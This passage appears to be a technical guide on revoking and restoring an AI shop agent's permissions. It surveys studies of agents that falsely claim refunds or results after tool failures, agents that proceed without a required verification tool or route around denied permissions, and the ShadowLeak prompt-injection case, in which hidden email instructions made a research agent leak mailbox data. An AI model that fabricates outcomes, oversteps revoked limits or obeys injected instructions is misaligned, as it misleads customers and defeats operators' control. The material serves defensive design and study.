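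Zhu and Wang's remedy gives each period of an agent's authority a number. Demotion retires the current number, and the service that performs the final action then refuses new work that depends on it. They call this refusal a fence. In their tests, a job scheduled earlier still took effect in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that retired the number without a fence. The fence rejected the job in all four runs that used it, including one after a restart. The tests were small and involved no outside providers, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how often late actions occur.

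Zhu and Wang's system reports that the old authority can cause no further actions, that it still can, or that the answer is unknown. If a shop's payment provider offers no way to check pending requests, the answer is still unknown after an hour of waiting.

### Subagents with their own permissions

Tallam's rule, under which a subagent can do only what everyone above it in the chain may do, works well when the subagent's authority comes from a single chain, but a shared subagent may have several. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data export that a subagent schedules before the organisation withdraws its manager's permission. The export must not run if the subagent's right to export came only through the manager, but it may run if the organisation also gave the subagent that right directly. Before the withdrawal, the same agents can do the same things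 in both cases, so the operator needs a record of who granted each permission as well as a list of current permissions.

Suppose the shop's support agent and its warehouse agent share a subagent that makes payments. Shutting down the subagent would stop the warehouse's legitimate work. *VERA* (2026), a design for withdrawing single links in a delegation chain, requires that an agent stay active if it has another valid source of authority. But if the subagent carries on, it might use authority from the warehouse to pay the support agent's queued refund. Zhu and Wang prevent this by allowing old work to continue only after the system has explicitly moved it to a source of authority that is sufficient on its own. The coat refund would wait in the queue while warehouse payments continued.

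### Access that ends with each subtask

An operator has less access to withdraw in an emergency if the agent gives up access when it no longer needs it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies coding agents that receive access for one part of a task and keep it after that part ends. It proposes a remedy called PORTICO, software that checks every tool call against a written contract for the task.

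The contract lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later and what it may never use. When the agent makes an allowed request, PORTICO issues a temporary handle that permits only a particular kind of action on a particular resource, such as a file. A trusted event, such as passing tests or a person's decision to revoke access, closes the grant. The handle then disappears from the agent's options, and PORTICO rejects any attempt to use it again. The agent's statement that it has finished or needs more time has no effect on the grant.

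Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. In one test, both versions completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent tried to reread a file after its access should have ended, PORTICO refused every time and the other version allowed it every time. In a scripted test, PORTICO blocked all six attempts to write through an old handle, and the other version allowed all six. The results were the same in six cases where a live model was instructed to reuse its old access. These results confirm that withdrawal works when every action passes through PORTICO, but they don't measure how often agents would misuse old access.

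The tighter control reduced task completion in some tests. On tasks that needed temporary access, PORTICO finished 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for a fixed list of permissions. On real software projects, PORTICO and the non-revoking version both finished all 14 tasks in the main test. In supplementary runs, PORTICO finished 31 of 42, while the non-revoking version finished all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes this gap to contracts that closed access too early or provided no trusted way to reopen it, and to models that didn't request new access.

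PORTICO's guarantee also assumes that it handles requests one at a time. If it has already approved a call when the grant closes, the system must check the handle again immediately before the action. The €80 payment needs this second check because the demotion could arrive after the agent requests the refund but before the payment goes out.

### What the agent needs to know

Revoking a permission doesn't change the conversation the model is working from, which may still contain a plan that needs that permission, such as issuing a refund. Hiding the tool doesn't reliably reduce forbidden requests. In one set of PORTICO tests, agents made 67 forbidden requests when they saw only their current access and 84 when they saw a broader set of options. In another set, they made more when they saw only their current access, 48 compared with 39.

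A direct notice works much better with capable models. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested five models on 18 tasks that involved changing records on local services. The instructions allowed a change only while its approval, and the conditions behind that approval, still held. Partway through, the approval or one of those conditions changed. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool to check. The service in this part of the study would still accept the action, as a payment service might if it hadn't yet registered a demotion. The table counts runs in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorised change.

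| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter blocked the rest. GPT-5.6 used the status tool after nearly every change, but the other models often didn't, so an operator should send the notice without waiting for the agent to use the tool. But a notice can't replace a technical block. In 12 of Qwen's 15 unauthorised completions after a notice, the model had requested the change together with the preparation step, before the notice could arrive.

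The notice should state the current permissions plainly. Choi and colleagues gave four open-weight models short summaries of past grants and withdrawals and asked whether an action was still allowed. The questions came in pairs with opposite answers, and the models got both right in at most 2 of 16 pairs. When also given a trusted "allow" or "deny", they got 15 or 16 pairs right. The models may have failed because a short summary can omit the grant that decides the case, not because they reason badly about permissions. Either way, the result suggests that the harness should work out the answer and give it to the agent.

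Naming something the agent may still do also helps. Santos-Grueiro ran coding tasks in which the agent lost permission to publish to the live system, but its instructions named a separately approved test system as the alternative. After a refusal, GPT-5.6 and the two Claude models published to the test system in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. In the coat case, the notice could tell the agent that it can no longer edit records or issue refunds, that the €80 remains unpaid, and that it should tell the customer a person will decide. Otherwise the agent might falsely tell her the money is on its way.

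### What customers and staff need to know

The customer needs to know that the shop hasn't paid the refund, that a person will decide on it, and when she can expect an answer. She doesn't need to hear about the agent's faults. If she has left the chat, a read-only agent can't contact her, so an employee must do so or the shop must send a fixed automatic message.

Staff need to know that the agent no longer handles refunds, or they may assume it is still processing them. They also need a list of the frozen jobs with the last confirmed step of each. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, recommends that a blocked action produce a short packet for the person in charge, with the reason for the block, the current state and a proposed next action that the software has prepared but not carried out. The slides also warn against treating an operator's absence as permission.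 If nobody reviews the coat refund by Saturday night, it should stay frozen.

### Releasing the backlog

By Monday morning, the shop may have 200 prepared refunds waiting. Some will be out of date or duplicated. One customer phoned on Saturday and an employee refunded her by hand, another decided to keep his coat, and a third asked twice, so the agent prepared two refunds. If a manager releases all 200 at once, the shop may pay some people twice and pay others who are owed nothing.

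Rechecking the facts just before each payment catches most of these errors. The software should confirm that the return is still open and unpaid, and that the amount is still right. If any of these facts has changed, the software stops and prepares a new request for approval. In UT Austin's sample code, an approval applies to one exact action, expires after 15 minutes and works only once. A shop could allow more than 15 minutes, but it should count from the approval rather than from the draft, which may already be two days old.

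The permission check and the action have to happen in the same step. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro tested a workflow that checked an approval and then sent the change to a separate ticket service. When the approval disappeared after the check but before the workflow sent the change, the change still went through in all 15 runs. This stopped when the approval service issued a single-use pass for the exact change, and the ticket service used up the pass and made the change in a single step.

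Carrying out one approved action can invalidate the approval of another in the same batch. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, five models each submitted two changes to the same ticket, and a person approved both against the same version of the ticket. The first change created a new version, so the second approval no longer applied. The standard approval software carried out the second change anyway in all five cases, while the variant with a final check refused it. Two refunds for the same coat create the same problem, because paying the first settles the debt that justified the second.

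Rechecking can still miss a repeated click. An employee might release the €80 refund, see the connection time out, and click again before the order shows the refund as paid. The shop can guard against this by attaching the same unique key, often called an idempotency key, to every attempt at that refund. A payment service that supports such keys recognises the repeat and doesn't pay again.

Agents don't always repeat a request exactly. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* warns that after a timeout, an agent may change the details, split the request or switch tools, so the new attempt no longer carries the old key. If the agent splits an €80 refund into two of €40, each may look like a new refund. The shop's software should therefore create the key from the return itself, such as "refund for return 4417", and refuse to pay more than €80 in total on that return. The key won't catch a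 refund an employee made by hand on the payment provider's website, so the shop needs both safeguards.

Before releasing anything, staff should cancel the agent's unfinished copies of these jobs. Otherwise the agent could resume the coat refund when its permissions return, even though an employee has already paid it. The shop can then release a small batch and compare it with the payment provider's records before releasing more.

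### Who restores permissions, and on what evidence

*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes Google's plan for controlling what people and AI agents can access at work. The system can withdraw some or all of a user's access when it detects a risk. Sometimes the user can regain access by passing a check, such as touching a security key, but in other cases only the security team can restore it, perhaps after interviewing the user and their manager. These checks suit a suspected stolen account but don't help much with an agent that misreads the refund policy, since proving who is using the agent doesn't improve its decisions.

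The agent shouldn't be able to restore its own access by reporting that it has fixed the problem. PORTICO follows this rule by letting a closed grant reopen only after a new trusted event, such as a person's approval. At the shop, whoever maintains the agent and whoever is responsible for refunds could decide together whether to restore access. They should first know what caused the bad refunds, see the corrected agent handle the same requests properly in a test, and account for every payment whose outcome was unclear.

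Staff should usually restore permissions one at a time, starting with those where mistakes are easiest to correct. The shop might first let the agent edit delivery notes, then send replies, and only later issue refunds up to €20. If problems recur, staff will have a good idea which permission to withdraw.

The last step can work like a circuit breaker's trial call. While the breaker is "half-open", a successful call restores normal service and a failed one brings back the block. An agent's call doesn't count as a success just because it goes through, so a person must compare each trial refund with the shop's policy, preferably before the shop sends the money.

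A handful of good trials proves little. If the agent still gets 5% of refunds wrong and its errors are independent, the chance that 20 trials contain no errors is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so it would pass about one time in three. After n trials without an error, the shop can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is about 14% for 20 trials and 3% for 100. The trials should also include the kind of request that caused the demotion, because 20 ordinary returns might not test the fault at all. If several copies of the agent are running, they need to share one allowance of trial refunds. Ten copies with five trials each could make 50 payments before anyone reviews the first.

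Restored access, like withdrawn access, can take time to take effect. Microsoft reports that when an administrator disables an account and soon re-enables it, the delay is typically 15 minutes for SharePoint Online and Teams and 35 to 40 minutes for Exchange Online. An operator who finds the agent still locked out of email after ten minutes should wait before granting it broader access.

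## How do agents behave when their tools are taken away?

Suppose the shop has withdrawn its agent's refund tool, and a customer asks for her €80 back. An honest agent would tell her that it can't issue refunds and that staff will decide. A dishonest agent could tell her that the money is on its way. That would be fabrication, which means claiming a result the agent didn't obtain or an action it didn't carry out. It could also admit that it hasn't issued the refund but invent a reason, such as a privacy rule.

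Researchers have barely studied how agents behave after an operator deliberately demotes them. The closest evidence comes from fault-injection experiments, in which researchers make tools fail or refuse calls and record what the agent does next. These experiments are a reasonable guide because a refused call can look the same to the model whether a service has broken or an operator has withdrawn a permission. However, many of them involve only looking up information, and few involve sending messages or making payments.

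Agents sometimes claim to have acted even when all their tools work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this "false success" and describes customers who believe the problem is fixed while the order stays open and no refund arrives. Rates of false success ranged from 13% to 89% across models. In one test environment, agents read records, changed nothing and then reported that they had finished. A read-only agent could do the same because it can still read records.

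According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI now check their own models for false claims of success, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. If a payment subagent reported a refund that never happened, the shop's main agent might repeat the false report to the customer.

### Nine kinds of tool failure

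Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks. Eight tools let the agents read and write files, query a database, request pages from a local web server, run simple commands and do arithmetic. In each faulted run, one tool failed in one of nine ways. Some of the failures were real, such as a permission denial in which the operating system itself refused to open a file. Every task had a second route to the right answer.

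The experiment produced 2,100 faulted runs. An AI judge compared each final answer with the known correct one and labelled it correct, fabricated or an honest failure. Giving no answer counted as an honest failure. The table shows the four agents' combined results for five of the nine faults.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data missing | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
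| Garbled data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| All nine faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

Missing data caused the most fabrication. In one run, the tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total across all rows. The true total was $48,750. In 91% of the runs with missing or garbled data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once, so it usually saw the data only once.

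Permission denial is the fault most like a demotion. Agents usually reported it honestly, but they fabricated a value in about one run in seven. Fabrication here means any wrong or unsupported value, including one caused by an honest mistake on a second route. Even so, an operator shouldn't assume that an agent will always report that it was denied permission.

Fabrication rates also varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of its runs, Llama-3.1-70B in 18.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0% and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%. None of these is among today's strongest models. Most of the tasks involved finding and combining information, and none involved sending an email or making a payment. An agent that can't open a file has to make up a figure or find it elsewhere before it can report one, while an agent that can't make a payment needs only to tell the customer, falsely, that it has paid.

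When Kaynar and colleagues gave the agents a short instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value, fabrication after a permission denial fell from 15% to 6%. The instruction didn't reduce fabrication when part of the data was missing, presumably because the agents hadn't noticed the gap.

### Explicit errors and silent failures

These results suggest that a demoted agent should get a clear refusal rather than a call that silently does nothing. Kaynar and colleagues tested part of this idea on 27 tasks by interrupting the same tool at the same point and changing only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data, 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when they received a message that the data was unavailable. The benefit of a clear denial over partial data varied widely by model. DeepSeek-V4's fabrication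 rate fell from 25% to zero, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 37% to 33%.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 tasks, including file management, trading and travel booking. When a tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, they did so in 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded, so some of their apparent vigilance was probably a tendency to report problems even when there were none.

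*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper difference. The researchers asked for exact values, such as an account balance, when the only available tool returned nothing usable. Their main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave no dishonest answers in 172 cases where the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of answers were dishonest. Almost all of these stated a value the tool's result did not support.

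No dishonest answers in 172 cases is still compatible with a low true rate. By the formula used earlier for trial refunds, and treating the cases as independent, the upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/172) ≈ 1.7%

That is far below the 15.3% that Kaynar and colleagues found after permission denials. One likely reason is that Kaynar's agents had longer tasks and other data they could use to construct a wrong answer, while the agents in the study by Sethi and colleagues had one question, one tool and no other data. The shop's agent is more like Kaynar's, since it can still read orders, old messages and help pages.

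The redaction result matters for any reduced mode that hides customer data. If the shop masks addresses but its order lookup still returns a success status, the agent may treat the mask as a real address or invent one. It would be safer for the lookup to return a message that the address was withheld, with the reason.

Returning an empty list is a poor way to block a lookup, because the agent may tell the customer that she has no orders. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) sent four older models empty, incomplete or garbled results marked as successful. The agent presented the result as real in 56.6% of 396 valid responses. Singh counts "no transactions found" as a fabrication if the agent states it as a verified fact. Sethi and colleagues found a dishonesty rate of only 8.1% for empty results, but they used a newer model and different rules for judging answers, so the two rates aren't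 comparable.

Ordinary services can also fail silently by accident. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) sent similar searches to a commercial data service. One search filtered by company size and found 28,417 people. When the size range was punctuated differently, the service ignored the filter and returned 160,884. It reported success both times. The shop should test a payment service with a forbidden request before relying on it to refuse a demoted agent.

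None of these experiments tested a refund call that returns "success" without doing anything. In that case, the agent would very likely tell the customer that her money was coming. It would be repeating a false result from the shop's own software, not fabricating one, so neither an honesty instruction nor a better model would reliably prevent the false statement.

An operator may have reason not to tell an agent about a restriction if an attacker may control it. A refusal reveals the restriction, and agents sometimes look for another route to a blocked goal. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change file permissions, DeepSeek-V4's success on denied files rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. MI9's isolation level conceals the restriction by returning realistic responses, but that suits only an agent that no longer serves customers or staff.

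### Does more reasoning help?

The evidence is mixed on whether models that reason at length before acting handle a lost tool more honestly. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. But when Kraishan compared reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same three families, the reasoning models treated tool failures as problems 9.3 percentage points less often. They changed their next action more often but were no more likely to complete the task.

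The two studies measured different things. In Kraishan's study, an agent that noticed a problem and adapted without mentioning it would count as having failed to notice it. But customers also see only what the agent writes, so a shop can't assume a reasoning model will tell them about a missing tool.

### When the tool is missing from the start

Most of the agents described so far could call a tool and see it fail. A demoted agent may instead start a conversation without the tool, and must work out from its list of available tools that it can't do what the customer wants.

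*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each pair, but in the other a single change means it should stop and tell the user. One of the eight kinds of change leaves the agent without a tool it needs. On those pairs, the models handled both versions correctly 67% of the time on average, the highest average for any of the eight kinds. Scores ranged from 38.0% for GPT-4o to 96.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

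Across the eight kinds of change, agents in the "should stop" version stopped and told the user in 59.9% of runs. In 17.8%, they took no critical action but didn't clearly refuse or ask for clarification, which could leave a customer waiting for a refund nobody is working on. In 19.7%, they went ahead without warning the user. In the remaining 2.6%, they took the action and then claimed they hadn't.

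Some of these failures show that removing the wrong tool could make an agent more dangerous. In one task, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that the tool for verifying a $500 transfer was missing, then made the transfer anyway. If the shop removed the order lookup to protect customer data but kept the refund tool, the agent might pay refunds without checking the orders. An operator should remove write tools before the read tools they depend on.

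The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool use, has a category for missing functions. The test withholds a tool that the task needs and supplies it in a later turn, so the agent should recognise that it can't proceed yet. Scores on the leaderboard depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran the leaderboard's tests with a different harness, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on multi-turn tasks rose from 36.3% to 61.4%. Its score fell from 93.7% to 77.7% on requests that none of the available tools could serve, where the model should call nothing. A business therefore can't predict its own agent's behaviour from leaderboard scores, even if it uses the same model.

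Kraishan used tasks from the same leaderboard but removed a tool partway through. The agents noticed the removal in 91.2% of trials, but they reached the same final state as a fault-free run in only 39.9%. Two fault-free runs matched each other 63.3% of the time. Timeouts, renamed parameters and wrong values had no clear effect on this measure. After a demotion, some of the drop is intentional, since the operator wants the refund to remain unpaid. But the measure doesn't distinguish the step that needed the missing tool from work the agent could still have finished.

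Some agents never try to use a tool. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removed tools that were critical to a task and found that agents often continued anyway, sometimes with correct outputs. In 91% of 100 such cases checked manually, the agent answered without calling any required tool. The models may have memorised the answers from public datasets. But an agent is guessing if it says whether the shop paid a particular customer yesterday without looking it up, because no model can have memorised that.

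*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with faults modelled on problems reported for public tool servers. The faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. In 27 of 450 runs with faults (6.0%), the agent gave a plausible answer with little or no evidence from its tools. This also happened in 21 and 16 runs out of 450 in the two conditions without faults, so the faults probably weren't the main cause of these answers.

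In 17 of the 27 runs, the agent hadn't called a tool at all. The experiment covered only two models, both from OpenAI's open gpt-oss family, but it exposes a gap in any plan that relies on tools refusing calls. An agent that tells the customer her refund is on its way without trying to issue one never receives a refusal that could correct it.

### Hiding the tool or refusing the call

An operator can remove the refund tool from the agent's list, or leave it there and refuse every call. Removing it lets the agent plan within its limits from the start. If the tool stays listed, the agent may promise a refund and mark the order "refunded" before its call is refused. Liu and colleagues saw a similar problem when seven models cancelled a flight before detecting a contradiction in the rebooking instructions.

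When an agent tries to use a blocked tool, the refusal can include an explanation of what happened. If the tool is absent instead, the agent may have no information about why, or about whether anyone else can help, so it has to guess what to tell the customer.

The results of Liu and colleagues allow a rough comparison, because one kind of change leaves the agent without a necessary tool and another makes a tool fail during the task. Considering only pairs in which the agent completed the workable version, the 17 models correctly stopped about 78% of the time when the tool was missing and 76% when it failed. These are averages of the published scores for each model, and they hide large differences:

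| Model | Stopped when tool missing | Stopped when tool failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 93% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 31% |

The two columns suggest that whether hiding or refusing is better may depend on the model. They come from different tasks, with fewer than 40 pairs of each kind, so they don't show that hiding is better for Gemini or that refusing is better for GPT.

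Visible tools can also distract an agent from questions it could answer unaided. In *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), models were given 2,945 questions they had already answered correctly, this time with an unnecessary tool available, and got 1,056 wrong. One model had recognised an anemometer, which measures wind speed, but with the tool present it replied that it could only provide weather information. This is only weak evidence for hiding disabled tools, since the tool in that experiment wasn't disabled. It also suggests that demotion could, as a side effect, make an agent decline questions it can answer. For example, an agent left with only an order-lookup tool might decline to explain how to wash a coat.

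None of these experiments ran the same task with a tool hidden in some runs and refused in others, then compared what the agent told the user. Santos-Grueiro's PORTICO tests came closest, with mixed results, but they counted forbidden requests rather than false statements.

An operator can both hide a tool and reject calls to it, since hiding a tool may not block it. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) describes a test with OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, in which the server removed a tool mid-session. A call that used the tool's saved definition still reached the server, which rejected it. An agent that remembers a hidden tool may therefore still call it and be refused, so the operator should write a clear refusal message.

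### What the refusal should contain

*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tests how the wording of an error message affects five recent OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. In one group of tasks, a service refused a single tool because the session lacked permission, and the agent could fix this by logging in again. When the message gave only the cause, agents ended the turn without fixing the problem in at least 89% of trials. Xu and Wu treat this as a failure because a fix was available, but an operator who has just demoted an agent would want it to leave the restriction in place.

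When the error message included "Please re-authorize to continue", the agents instead logged in again and completed 28% of the tasks. They completed 53% when the message named the login tool. A standard error message that invites the agent to reconnect could undermine a demotion, especially if a new login restores the old permissions. The shop should check the messages its payment and email services send, since whoever wrote them probably wasn't thinking of demoted agents.

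Vague messages have a different drawback, which is that they seem to encourage agents to try again. Xu and Wu made a service reject a call for exceeding a usage limit, in tasks where a retry would have worked. Agents completed 59% of these tasks after the message "Operation failed", but only 5% after a message that explained the limit. After a demotion, a retry might reach a service that hasn't yet registered the change and still allows the action.

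GPT-6 Astra, the newest and largest model in the study, followed the wording of error messages most literally. When a login had expired and the message stated only the cause, it failed to make the repair in 25% of trials. The failure rate rose to 94% when the message also said to run a command in a terminal, which the agent didn't have. Agents also tended to follow a suggestion that named one of their own tools, so a refusal should mention a write tool only if the operator wants the agent to use it.

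Some models disregard a tool's refusal. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) deleted the answers to a set of questions from a collection of Wikipedia passages, then gave the questions to seven agents. The search tool either returned irrelevant passages, as it normally would, or refused in one of several ways. The table shows the average rate at which each group of models declined to answer, which was the desired response.

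| What the agent received | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages | 24.4% | 1.4% |
| Irrelevant passages with a warning | 29.2% | 1.8% |
| A bare code meaning "no result" | 79.5% | 2.9% |
| The code and an explanation | 83.7% | 3.2% |
| The code, an explanation and advice to search differently or answer "unknown" | 92.5% | 5.9% |
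| Irrelevant passages, with a rule in the system prompt to answer "unknown" without evidence | 32.3% | 17.3% |

The two stronger Claude models mostly answered from memory, and after a refusal with an explanation they got 39% of the questions right. That may be acceptable for general knowledge, but the shop's agent, without access to the help pages, might recite a typical returns policy instead of the shop's own. Both models responded better to a rule in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), so the shop should put the restriction there as well as in the refusal.

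Another model, Search-R1, almost never declined. Its developers had trained it to search and rewarded only correct answers. In 72% of its wrong answers after a refusal, it reported, in its reasoning, a finding it had never seen. An operator who has specially trained a model to complete tasks should check for this before relying on refusals.

General safety language can cause a different kind of dishonesty. When Singh added instructions to protect privacy and not share restricted information, the percentage of responses that blamed a nonexistent policy for a failed tool rose from 0.25% to 3.95%. The shop should give the agent a true reason that it can pass on to customers, so that it doesn't have to invent one.

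Taken together, these findings suggest a refusal along these lines:

> The refund was not issued. You no longer have permission to issue refunds, and another attempt will also fail. Tell the customer that the shop has not paid the €80 and that an employee will decide by Monday.

This message gives the outcome, the cause and a next step the agent can still take. It doesn't mention logging in or any other tool. It combines advice from experiments on different tasks, so the shop should test it on its own agent, including in conversations where the customer insists.

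### Checking the reply

Even with a good refusal, some replies are false, so the shop may want its software to check each answer before the customer sees it. Sethi and colleagues required the model to write a line before its answer stating whether the retrieval had worked. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. With the standard prompt of CrewAI, a popular agent framework, they fell from 28.29% to 6.09%. When the model left the line out, it fabricated almost half the time, so software could do part of the checking by holding back any answer without the line.

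Kaynar and colleagues used a more elaborate monitor. A stronger model looked for signs of trouble after an error, and ordinary code checked whether the values in the agent's final answer appeared in any tool result. If they didn't, the agent could revise the answer once. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The monitor helped much less when part of the data was missing, because the wrong answer matched the incomplete data the agent had received.

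False refund claims should be easier to catch. Once the shop has withdrawn the refund tool, its software can hold any reply that mentions a completed refund unless the payment provider's records show one, perhaps because an employee issued it. This check could miss an unusual phrase such as "you're all sorted", but it wouldn't rely on the agent to notice its own mistake. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) supports this approach. In its tests, many agents mentioned a warning that a result had failed, but outcomes varied far less between models when the harness, rather than the agent, decided what to do with the result.

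## What harm can an agent still do in read-only mode?

A read-only agent can still leak what it reads, give wrong answers that people act on, and keep using information that the operator meant to take away. The evidence comes from incidents and security research, none of which involved a demoted agent. It is still useful because most of the harm came through reading and answering, which read-only mode allows.

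### How reading can leak data

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. If the agent can read private data and has some way to send data out, the hidden instructions can make it leak that data.

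Researchers at the security company Radware (2025) demonstrated such a leak in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that reads many sources and writes a report. The attack, which they named ShadowLeak, worked when a user had connected the agent to both Gmail and web browsing (Paganini, *ShadowLeak*, 2025). The attacker only had to send the user an email with hidden instructions. When the agent processed that email, it collected sensitive information from the mailbox and sent it to the attacker. The user didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

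Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI told Radware on 3 September that the flaw was fixed. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so a business watching its own network would not have seen it leave. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft*, mentions no confirmed exploitation. This is weak evidence that no one was attacked if, as Radware believes, victims had almost no way to notice. Radware sells security products and has an interest in alarming buyers, but OpenAI's fix suggests the flaw was real.

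The leak required only that the agent read mail and browse, so an operator who took away its permission to send email would not have stopped it. Waghmare and Sufi found the same gap in a rule that covered only writes.

The shop's agent is exposed too, because it reads text from strangers. A complaint or an order's delivery notes could contain hidden instructions. An attacker who is chatting with the agent doesn't need it to have web access to get data out, since its answers go straight to him. The best protection against this is to limit the order lookup to the customer in the chat, so that the agent has little data to reveal.

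### What OpenAI's Lockdown Mode restricts

ChatGPT has a setting called Lockdown Mode that limits the ways data can leave. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) recommends it for a small group of users with high security needs, such as executives and security teams, and describes it as unnecessary for most people.

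OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists what the setting changes. It disables both Deep Research, which ShadowLeak targeted, and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites. ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, and it may not display images from the web. Code written in Canvas, an editing workspace inside ChatGPT, can't use the network. Users can still browse, but only saved copies of pages, so results may be out of date or missing.

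Limiting browsing to saved copies of pages matters because fetching a live page can leak private data in the address requested. A saved copy comes from inside OpenAI's network, so no data leaves it. Web images carry a similar risk, since displaying one usually means requesting it from its server.

OpenAI describes these restrictions as deterministic, meaning they don't depend on the model recognising an attack. They should hold even if hidden instructions have completely misled the model.

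The mode doesn't affect ChatGPT's memory, file uploads or conversation sharing. It also doesn't change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so an organisation that uses both products would have to restrict Codex separately.

The treatment of apps depends on the account. On personal accounts, the mode blocks live access to outside services, and also write actions that conflict with its protections. Apps can still use data they have already synced, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*. In company workspaces, the mode doesn't automatically switch off apps. Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow, and OpenAI ranks the options for them by the risk of a leak:

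| Action | Risk | OpenAI's reasoning or advice |
|---|---|---|
| Read from or write to an untrusted app | High | Enable only apps you trust |
| Write to a trusted app where outsiders might see the result | High | An attacker could see the result |
| Write to a trusted app where only trusted people see the result | Medium, but above reads | The action has side effects |
| Read from a trusted app | Medium | The app may hold data worth stealing |
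| Read from an index that administrators manage | Medium | Fewer live requests, but the index may still expose sensitive data |

OpenAI considers it riskier to read from an untrusted app than to write to a trusted one whose contents only colleagues can see. An ordinary read-only mode would still allow the riskier read and block the less risky write. OpenAI rates none of the actions in its ranking as low risk.

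OpenAI doesn't guarantee that Lockdown Mode prevents every leak. Data could still escape through apps that remain on, unforeseen combinations of features, or new techniques. Personal users can also switch the mode off for a single chat. The mode doesn't stop prompt injection, so hidden instructions in an uploaded file or a saved web page can still distort an answer.

The Decoder calls the mode a band-aid because it blocks only the last step of a theft. That is fair, but blocking that step is valuable when nobody can reliably block the earlier ones. The Decoder also quoted OpenAI's help page as stating that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk", but the page now describes it as a known security risk.

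### "No writes" and "no outbound data" are different restrictions

Lockdown Mode isn't a read-only mode. A company can switch it on and still let ChatGPT edit records in a trusted app. Conversely, an agent without a single write tool can send data out if it can load live web pages. The difference is easy to see in things the shop's agent might do:

| Action | Write action? | Could it carry data out? |
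|---|---|---|
| Search saved copies of the help pages | No | No |
| Load a live web page | No | Yes |
| Answer a customer in the chat | No | Yes |
| Add a note that only staff can see | Yes | Only if something later copies the note outside |
| Email a customer | Yes | Yes |

If a software error has made the agent pay refunds twice, the shop needs to remove its write access, and live web access matters much less. If the shop suspects that hidden instructions are steering the agent, it also needs to block the ways the agent can send data out, including lookups that seem harmless.

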